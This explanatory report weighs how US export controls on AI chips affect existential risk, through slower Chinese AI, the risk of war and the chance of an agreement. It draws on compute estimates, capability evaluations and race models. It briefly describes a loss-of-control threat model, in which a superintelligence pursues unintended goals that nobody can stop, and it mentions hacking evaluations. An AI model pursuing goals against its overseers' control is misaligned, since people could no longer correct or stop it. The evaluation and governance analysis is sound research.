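# Do AI export controls lower or raise total existential risk, given that they slow AI and may make war more likely?

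## What do the export controls restrict, and why is their effect on existential risk disputed?

Export controls are government rules that ban companies from selling listed goods, software or services to foreign buyers, or require them to get a licence first. On 7 October 2022 the United States imposed such controls, aimed at China, on the advanced chips that run artificial intelligence (AI) and the equipment for making them. A week later Stephen Clare (2022) asked how the policy would affect existential risk in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and concluded that he could not tell. He expected the controls to slow Chinese AI but did not know whether the delay would be years or decades, and he said that in the long run they might spur China to build a powerful industry of its own.

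Clare found the effect on war even harder to judge. He thought it plausible that cutting trade in critical goods makes conflict more likely, because each side then has less to lose from a broken supply chain, though he called the evidence that trade promotes peace surprisingly mixed. He also thought the controls could make war less likely if the danger is greatest when one great power overtakes another, because they could postpone that moment. He did not know which effect is larger, and wrote that if the controls do raise the chance of war, their net effect on total existential risk is unclear.

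Existential risk here means the probability of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Even a war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. Total existential risk includes the risk from every cause, so a policy could make AI safer and still raise the total.

AI could cause an existential catastrophe in several ways. Researchers most often discuss loss of control, in which developers build a superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task) that pursues goals they did not intend, and nobody can stop it. A person or group could also misuse a capable model to help make a weapon such as an engineered pathogen. Finally, a government or company could use AI to seize power permanently. Tyrants have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, who might refuse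 to obey, but a ruler with sufficiently advanced AI might not need any of them.

A war between the United States and China would raise total existential risk mainly by making other catastrophes more likely, since even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Researchers call such a war a risk factor. Governments at war might rush AI into use with fewer checks, revive biological weapons programmes, or abandon any agreements they had on either.

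Compute is the processing power available to train and run AI models. Export controls act on compute because it is the ingredient of AI that a government can most easily withhold: the best chips are physical objects that come from a handful of firms, while ideas and data cross borders easily. The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time, and the lead is how many months the leading country's best models are ahead of its rival's.

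### The four points that the October 2022 rules hit

The United States had earlier tried a narrower restriction. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, as Gregory Allen recounts in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Direct sales ended, but shell companies kept buying the chips, and China's National University of Defense Technology built new supercomputers with them. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which deliberately ties commercial technology to the armed forces, made it nearly impossible to supply civilian buyers without also supplying the military. In 2022 the Biden administration stopped trying to separate the two and applied restrictions to the whole country.

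The controls covered chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition targeted chips that work together by the thousand in data centres, where companies train large AI models, and exempted the fast processors in games consoles. Sellers could apply for a licence, but officials told them to expect a refusal. The ban also applied to foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. One broker estimated that Nvidia, the American chip designer, made about 95% of AI chip sales in China at the time.

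A ban on chip sales alone might have backfired. When news of it leaked in September 2022, critics objected that the money Chinese customers had been paying Nvidia would now go to Chinese designers, giving them the scale to compete. Allen called that reasoning sound and argued that the rest of the package was meant to address it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still warning President Donald Trump in 2026 that the restrictions strengthen Chinese rivals, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. Nvidia's revenue depends on the outcome of this argument, as does the position of American AI companies that compete with Chinese ones and gain from the controls.

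Engineers need specialised software to design modern chips, and three firms with most of their staff in the United States dominate the market for it. Clare described the October rules as a ban on selling this software to Chinese companies. Allen gives a more exact account, in which roughly 28 Chinese organisations on American blacklists were already being refused it and the new rules added a means of enforcement. Any factory that made a high-end AI chip for a Chinese designer now risked losing access to American machinery. A Chinese firm could pirate the software and finish a design, but it would have nowhere outside China to get the chip made.

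China's remaining option was to make the chips at home, so the rules restricted equipment for making logic chips at the 16-nanometre generation or better and for making advanced memory chips. They also barred American citizens from helping to repair or maintain such machines in China. Intel had mass-produced 14-nanometre processors since 2014, while SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, reached that stage only in 2022. For many years American policy had aimed to keep China about two generations behind, and Allen read the new rules as an attempt to push China below the level it had already reached.

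The fourth restriction covered components for chip-making machines, in case China tried to build the machines itself. Allen judged this the most durable American advantage, because a Chinese equipment industry without foreign parts would have to repeat about seven decades of work. He was explaining the policy's purpose within days of its announcement, and he noted a large unknown, which was that Chinese companies had expected the equipment ban and bought far more machinery than they needed.

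### How the rules changed between 2023 and 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) restated their official purpose, which is to limit China's progress in weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, all of which advanced AI could improve. These are military and human-rights aims. The argument that the controls allow more time to make AI safe came from outside observers.

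Nvidia had been selling China chips that fell just under the 2022 thresholds, and the 2023 rule set new thresholds that covered them, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries, including some in the Middle East, and to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate. In December 2024, an update added certain kinds of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor that supplies it with data, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024).

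In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration went much further with what became known as the AI diffusion rule, which imposed a worldwide licence requirement on advanced chips. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. It also extended export controls to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, for the first time. Exporters were to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The administration put nothing in its place for eighteen months.

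Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in another country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres there sold computing power into China. Official guidance seemed to allow this. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that a company providing computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so falls outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

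Meanwhile, direct sales reopened. In December 2025, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful chip though no longer the company's best. In January 2026, BIS put this into law with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved the H200 and its equivalents from near-automatic refusal to case-by-case review. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, the exporter must show that the sales will not delay American customers' orders, and shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half of what the maker ships to American customers. The government also collects a 25% tariff on the chips as they pass through the United States on their way to foreign buyers, as Mondaq (2026) reported.

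Between December 2025 and May 2026, the administration approved the shipment of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips from Nvidia and AMD to Chinese companies, according to licensing data that a House committee released and Reuters reported. The approved chips may not all have been delivered, and early in 2026 it was unclear whether China wanted them. But approvals on this scale suggest that the controls are not the blockade that readers took the 2022 rules to be.

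Policy then tightened again. On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule, effective 19 November, on remote access, meaning the use of chips in somebody else's data centre. Anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know, or have reason to know, that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies headquartered in China or some twenty other countries under American arms restrictions. TPP, or total processing performance, measures a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 or H200 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 such chips, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from the technology site TechCrunch.

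That is a low ceiling. The chips that Washington approved for direct sale in the six months to May come to some 1,200 times as many, though some of them may be slower models. Nor can an operator stay under it by spreading the work over several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that function as one pool. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) sets out the other main provisions:

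- Data centres that already supply more than the limit to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.
- The rule reaches indirect use, such as a non-Chinese customer that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf.
- Systems that only rank or recommend products and content are exempt, provided the supplier reports them.
- Most sales of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence, unless the buyer is American.

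The rule also formally repealed the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The United States now has tighter controls than in 2024 on the hardware a Chinese company might use to train a model, but it no longer has a specific export control on the finished model.

The new rule's effect is uncertain. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an October 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Mint that the rule would be a big shift even if it were enforced half-heartedly. BIS's legal power to restrict remote access is also in doubt. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals, particularly where a Chinese company is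 the main user of a data centre. But it had also urged Congress to pass a bill on remote access, and WilmerHale observes that this suggests BIS thought it lacked the power. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the House has passed such a bill.

This history makes it hard to judge "the controls" as a single policy. In late 2022, they were close to a total ban on advanced AI chips. By the spring of 2026, they were a licensing system that left considerable room for direct sales and even more for rentals. Loosening the controls presumably reduces both their benefit and their harm, but perhaps not at the same rate, because Beijing's resentment of a ban may not fade when Washington starts to grant exceptions.

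### Slowing a rival and slowing the frontier

Export controls affect the pace of AI differently in China and the United States. They restrict China but do not limit what American companies, which are at the frontier, may build. They may speed up the frontier a little, since chips that Chinese customers cannot rent become available to others. Mint expects the November 2026 rule to shift computing power in Malaysia towards American companies, which have trouble building enough data centres at home. Lost sales to China could slow the frontier by leaving chip designers less money for the next generation, but it would be odd to rely on that for safety.

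The difference matters because it affects each danger differently. If loss of control is mainly a risk from the first superintelligence, and an American company is going to build it, then holding China back does not delay it. The controls then reduce that risk only if the American developer spends some of its longer lead on safety work, or if a Chinese developer would otherwise have come first and been more careless. Delaying the second-placed country has some value against misuse even if the leader does not slow down, because each additional developer with a highly capable model is another place from which criminals might steal or download it. As for a seizure of power, a longer American lead makes it less likely that the Chinese state gains lasting control over everyone else, but more likely that somebody in the United States does.

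A worldwide slowdown would postpone all of these dangers and give researchers more time, whoever was ahead. Export controls alone cannot produce one. The United States would also have to restrain its own companies, most plausibly under an agreement with China.

Readers who replied to Clare in 2022 disagreed along roughly these lines. aogara wanted American companies to develop advanced AI first because two of the leading ones had invested seriously in safety, and he knew of no major group in China that professed concern about existential risk from AI. ofer asked for evidence that the Chinese government cared any less than the American one, and pointed to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's 2019 principles, which called for research on the risks of superintelligence and for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". Sharmake thought that which country wins matters less than whether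 anyone can align advanced AI at all. Geoffrey Miller suggested that the policy might speed up AI development, because if the US government treats AI as an arms race, the Chinese government has every reason to put more money and talent into it.

### Three routes to total risk

The controls can affect total existential risk through AI development, war, and international agreement. The effect just described, through AI development, could raise or lower risk depending on what the leading developers do with a longer lead.

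On the second, the mechanisms that Clare identified have opposing effects, and the stakes are high enough that small changes in probability matter. In the same discussion, aogara judged it probably better to lose Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, than to raise the chance of nuclear war by 0.1%. He didn't explain how he arrived at that number, but it shows that, on some views, a small added risk of war might outweigh a real gain elsewhere. The first two mechanisms also interact. The controls are supposed to lengthen the lead over China, and a Chinese government that saw the gap growing might conclude that it should act soon.

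The third route is the least developed in Clare's post. He asked whether measures that raise tension would hamper cooperation on climate change, pandemics and the governance of space. The more direct concern is an agreement on AI itself, and aogara made an argument about this against the controls that does not depend on war. As long as Chinese developers rely on American chips, the US government can threaten to withhold them to secure safety standards. It loses that leverage once it has withheld the chips and China has built substitutes. One could answer that the US government could also offer to lift existing controls in exchange for safety standards.

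Events in November 2026 fit either reading. China's Commerce Ministry said that the remote-access rule violated understandings between Trump and President Xi Jinping, and it warned of countermeasures. Days later it extended its suspension of curbs on mineral exports to the United States. In Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, a researcher at the ministry said that Beijing still had many options and was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted.

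## How far have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The controls can slow Chinese AI only by reducing the number of advanced chips Chinese companies get. With fewer chips, the companies have less compute and reach a given level of AI later than they otherwise would. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, but most 2026 estimates put Chinese models only four to nine months behind American ones. Nobody knows how much of that lag the controls caused.

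### The compute gap

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI used customs records and Chinese production figures, which count chips by physical location, so the 10% excludes chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, tried to count every source in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100.

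| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million, out of roughly 20 million worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million, according to ChinaTalk. A second writer for the newsletter estimated the compute that Chinese models would need for training and use, and reached nearly the same total. Excluding the rented chips, China's share falls to about 9%, close to Epoch AI's figure.

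Estimates of China's computing power depend on the unit used. Chinese buyers lawfully acquired about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed to comply with the controls, but these equal only 224,000 H100s when converted to H100-equivalents. Yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running a finished model, because of its high memory bandwidth. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counted chips without adjusting for speed, and projected 14.3 million for the United States and 4.6 million for China by the end of 2025. That threefold gap understates the American advantage because American chips are faster, but the Chinese figure also leaves out smuggled and rented chips.

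Chinese factories are not close to replacing the chips that the controls keep out. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. David Feith's testimony to a Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), cited an estimate of 1–2% of total American output. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if the company cannot get foreign memory.

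High-bandwidth memory is Huawei's tightest constraint today. Nvidia has 73 times as much to use in 2026, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to drop to 11 by 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. Over the same two years, the compute Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Together, the 2028 ratios would leave Huawei with about 1% of Nvidia's compute. Huawei hopes to make up for its older manufacturing processes by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip built that way is not due until 2030.

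### Where the controls leak

Smuggling has been a major source of China's chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of all the compute there, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. But the evidence is thin. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025, which is lower than Epoch's, rose from 240,000 to 312,000 because of a single case, in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 over an alleged scheme to send some $2.5 billion of servers to China.

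Rented compute is harder still to measure, because cloud companies do not publish who uses their chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a range so wide that the true figure is close to unknown. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use distant chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data. A reader objected that this delay should not prevent training, and Chinese companies' practice supports him. Sam Bresnick (2026) writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that ByteDance and Alibaba train their language models in data centres in third countries. The November 2026 rule on remote access is aimed at such rentals, so the situation the estimates above describe may already be changing.

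The law also had a gap for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Biden administration had made the ban on sales to them part of the diffusion rule, and Feith told the Senate that when the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, it apparently stopped enforcing the ban too. For about a year, a Malaysian or Singaporean subsidiary could apparently buy servers full of Blackwells, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, that its parent could not buy in China. BIS announced on 31 May 2026 that such sales need a licence.

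Licensed sales could give China more compute than any other gap in the controls. Washington approved the sale of nearly 900,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026. If all of them were H200s, they would match everything that Chinese chipmakers had produced, by ChinaTalk's count. An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) found that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. But China had received no H200s as of April, according to Feith. Bresnick wrote in June that Beijing had not yet approved the imports, so until at least then the Chinese government was itself keeping out chips that Washington had agreed to let in.

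### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, Chinese models have reached a given score an average of seven months after US models, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. *CAISI's Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (2026)* found that this model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and matched a model only four months old in hacking ability. CAISI runs the Chinese models on its own servers and uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. It also switches off some of the American models' safeguards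 during capability tests so that refusals don't lower their scores.

Britain's AI Security Institute found a somewhat shorter lag, with leading Chinese models level with American ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025 (NDTV, *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote that the lag could be as long as nine months, and attributed it to both the export controls and a crackdown on copying American models (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

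These sources disagree about both the size of the gap and its trend. The British figures show it narrowing, while CAISI's April report showed it widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that an independent index by the testing company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap. The article also suggested that CAISI probably has its own political agenda.

One strong release can also make the gap look smaller for a few weeks. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index that month. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes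 technology gap with US* (2026). China could therefore be several months behind and still have a model very near the top just before the next American releases.

Gaps expressed in percentages are less reliable. Stanford University's AI Index found only a 2.7% difference in performance between the best American and Chinese models, as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But a small gap can mean that the tests have become too easy. On one set of school competition mathematics in CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of translating whole programs from one programming language to another, which no developer could have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the private test, although its developer,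 Z.ai, had described its coding ability as between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

All of the lags in months are differences between release dates. If American companies hold back strong models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is wider than any of these lags.

### Why is the model gap so much smaller than the compute gap?

Epoch AI finds that the compute of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. A sevenfold gap is a little under three doublings, so China's compute is roughly where America's was two years ago. If models depended on national compute alone, Chinese models would also be about two years behind, but they are closer to seven months behind.

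Part of the explanation is that companies, rather than countries, train models. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute does not go to frontier AI, and puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. China's 2.8 million could supply a developer of that size if the government pooled most of it, but the government has not done so. In the CSIS paper, Barath Harithas argued that national totals are the wrong measure because China needs only one laboratory with enough chips in one place. He thought China could probably already match the largest American training cluster of the time, with about 100,000 chips. The largest American sites have since grown, and Huawei's big data centre in Inner Mongolia, which has about 81,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, in Tennessee.

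Matching an existing model also takes less compute than being first to reach its level, because a follower knows which methods worked and can skip the experiments that failed. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, scored 147 on the capabilities index after a training run of about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Four months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 with 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as much. Epoch AI calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, and Grok 4 did not use compute especially efficiently, but the difference would be big even if the figure were far off.

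The controls have given Chinese engineers a strong reason to use their chips efficiently. DeepSeek trained on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. According to *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. The brief adds that such work occupies scarce engineers who might otherwise be improving the models.

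Another shortcut is distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers to a great many questions. Developers have long done this with their own models, but on 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese companies of doing it to American models on a large scale, The Korea Times reports. Distillation may transfer some skills better than others. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking, although it was near them on general rankings. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible reason.

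Export controls on chips do little about any of this, but they have more effect on how widely China can use a model once it exists. Every user and automated task takes up chips, so China may copy a model and still be unable to run many copies of it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom ICLE quotes, sees this as a large part of what the controls achieve. A lag in months does not capture this limit, which could matter a great deal if AI systems take over AI research, because a country's research effort would then depend on how many of them it could run. The Decoder notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say their models already speed up their research. The seven-month lag could therefore be a poor guide to the gap a few years from now.

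### What would China have built without the controls?

The seven-month lag does not isolate the effect of the controls, because the two countries differ in many other ways and nobody can observe a China that had free access to American chips after 2022. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, according to the AI Index. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Zilan Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Some of these differences would exist under any trade policy, although Qian thinks the shortage of compute makes Chinese laboratories less attractive to researchers.

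Statements by Chinese developers offer some evidence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. Feith points to similar remarks from Alibaba and Tencent. Developers might exaggerate the chip shortage to get the bans lifted, or play it down to attract investors.

The best evidence comes from comparing the chipmaker SMIC's output with its written plan. According to Gregory Allen, quoted by ICLE, SMIC intended to use its 7-nanometre process to make hundreds of thousands of wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut chips) a month. The controls on machinery held it to the low tens of thousands. SMIC might have missed its target anyway, but it is very unlikely that it would have missed by a factor of ten.

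Estimating how long the controls have delayed Chinese models takes some guesswork. If China would have had three times its current compute without them, it has lost about 1.6 doublings, or 14 months of growth in compute. China is two years behind in compute and about seven months behind in models. At the same ratio, the controls would have delayed Chinese models by about four months. The tripling is an assumption and the ratio may not be constant, but it is hard to get a delay of several years so far from numbers like these.

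Feith makes a strong case that the controls have slowed China. He thinks they work best on real chokepoints, especially the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it has been unable to sell them to China since 2019. Nvidia's best chips are now five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and Feith cites a forecast of 17 times by 2027. He also argues that Chinese companies would not go to such trouble to smuggle chips they did not need. But Feith is an advocate, and although smuggling shows that buyers value the chips, it doesn't show how many months they have lost. His point about Huawei is better supported, because Epoch AI's independent estimates show the same widening gap.

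The argument that the controls backfired rests on what critics warned in 2022, that Nvidia's Chinese customers would buy from Chinese designers instead. Those designers have since found plenty of buyers. By ChinaTalk's count, Alibaba's chip division had sold about 470,000 AI chips and Baidu's about 200,000. Z.ai trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese hardware. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Epoch AI found that software faults lead Chinese developers to prefer Western chips when they can get them, and each such project helps to fix those faults.

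Bresnick replies that China's leaders identified the weakness more than a decade ago and have spent tens of billions of dollars trying to fix it. They have also told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese firms. He expects the programme to continue whether or not chips are on sale, because Beijing knows Washington could cut off supplies at any time. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to provoke it.

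These replies explain why Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, but they apply less to private companies, which bought most of the chips and probably switched to Chinese ones sooner because of the ban. How much that matters depends on whether Chinese factories can meet the demand, which they currently cannot because of the separate restrictions on machinery and memory. The analyst Ben Thompson, whom ICLE cites, would therefore let Nvidia sell its chips but keep or even tighten the restrictions on machinery. His proposal would keep Huawei's main obstacle in place but immediately give Chinese developers more compute.

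### How the answer depends on when superintelligence arrives

According to ICLE, the value of the controls depends on how soon AI transforms the economy and warfare. If that happens within two or three years, China will still be short of chips and the controls will have worked. If it takes ten years or more, China will probably have its own chip industry by then, perhaps a stronger one than it would have built without the controls. In that case, the controls would have achieved little, and American companies would have lost their Chinese sales.

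Let *B* be the benefit of the controls if superintelligence comes while China is short of chips, *H* the harm if it comes after the controls have strengthened Chinese industry, and *p* the probability of the first case. Considering only China's progress in AI, the controls are worth having when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*. This requires *p* to be above one half if the harm would be as large as the benefit, but only above a quarter if the harm would be a third as large. Someone who accepts Bresnick's argument that Beijing would have built the industry anyway will think *H* is small, and so can support the controls even while expecting superintelligence to be fairly distant.

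The controls may constrain China more before they weaken. Harithas expected China to obtain enough chips for the training runs of the mid-2020s, but noted forecasts that a single frontier model could need millions of chips by 2030. A mix of smuggled, downgraded and domestically made chips would then no longer be enough. Along with Epoch AI's projections for Huawei, this suggests that the shortage will be most severe from about 2027 until at least the end of the decade. After that, the forecasts become much less reliable. Huawei was reportedly testing its own extreme ultraviolet machine, with volume production planned for 2027. If that machine or another approach succeeded, the shortage could ease quickly.

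Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) makes the clearest argument for loosening the controls. It accepts that a blockade might make sense if superintelligence were close and only the best American chips could produce it. But it argues that progress has plateaued, with larger models bringing only modest gains, and that future improvement will come from useful applications. On that view, strict controls shut American companies out of the largest chip market for very little benefit.

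AI progress did not plateau. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, the American frontier of December 2025, so GLM-5.2's scores give a rough idea of where that frontier stood. By July 2026 the best American model in CAISI's comparison, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, scored 80% on a private programming test where GLM-5.2 scored 42%, and 57% against 21% on a test of building working attacks on a web browser's code. Developers are also still scaling, with the total computing power of chips sold each quarter growing about 2.5 times a year. By late 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing that developers should deliberately slow down, as Qian discusses, which suggests that progress had not stalled.

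Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive vary, and rapid progress does not show that it is near. Amodei had earlier suggested 2026 or 2027 for "super powerful AI", but his company competes with Chinese developers and gains from the controls. Lambert, who discounted AI executives' forecasts because of their incentives, arrived at about 2030 or a little later. Even if he is right, Huawei would only just be introducing its stacked chips by then. The results of 2026 have therefore strengthened the case for the controls on this point. Brookings also argued that the controls seem to have had limited effect, since Chinese companies built highly capable models in spite of them. The 2026 results do not refute that argument, and a lag of only about seven months is some evidence for it.

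### Do the controls slow the frontier?

The controls may speed American companies up a little, because AI chips are in short supply. Memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor were the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. When these are scarce, a chip made for China uses supply that could have gone into a chip for another buyer. The January 2026 rule rests on the same premise, since it requires exporters to prove that sales to China will not delay American orders.

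The effect is probably modest. The United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. If all of the nearly 900,000 chips approved for China were H200s and went to American buyers instead, they would add about 6% to that total, or less than a month's growth at the current rate. The three million H200s in CFR's scenario would add about two and a half months' growth. The extra compute would be spread over many companies and uses, so the best American models would arrive earlier by less than these amounts.

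I found little evidence that lost sales to China have slowed frontier AI by cutting chip companies' revenue. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which ICLE cites, found that American makers of chip equipment replaced their lost Chinese sales with sales elsewhere within a few quarters, and that the first two years of controls were among their best ever. As long as demand for AI chips exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell American data centres the chips it may not sell to China. The controls have probably delayed Chinese AI by months and sped up American AI by days or weeks.

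## When does a longer lead over a rival make AI safer?

The controls have probably lengthened the American lead over China by a few months. That makes AI safer only if the leading developers use the time to work more carefully. Economists and philosophers have built models of technology races to find out when a leader would do so. In most of them, a longer lead makes the leader more cautious, except in some cases where the rivals are very hostile to each other or another competitor is close behind.

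### How a gap pays for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the simplest model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms every team.

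A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams each know both teams' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap *g*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Or the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *g*, which is worth about *s* − *g*. It will stay behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *g*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *g*/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety at *g*/*e*, or at 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity. It has no reason to be less careful, because it wins anyway.

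| Gap between the teams | Chance of disaster if enmity is 1 | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A leader can also make disaster more likely by being too careful, because a less careful follower may then overtake it. With a gap of 0.25 and an enmity of 0.5, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.5. If it chose 0.6, the follower's payoff would be 0.30 from letting the leader win and nearly 0.35 from overtaking. The follower would overtake with a safety level just under 0.35, and the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to about 65%.

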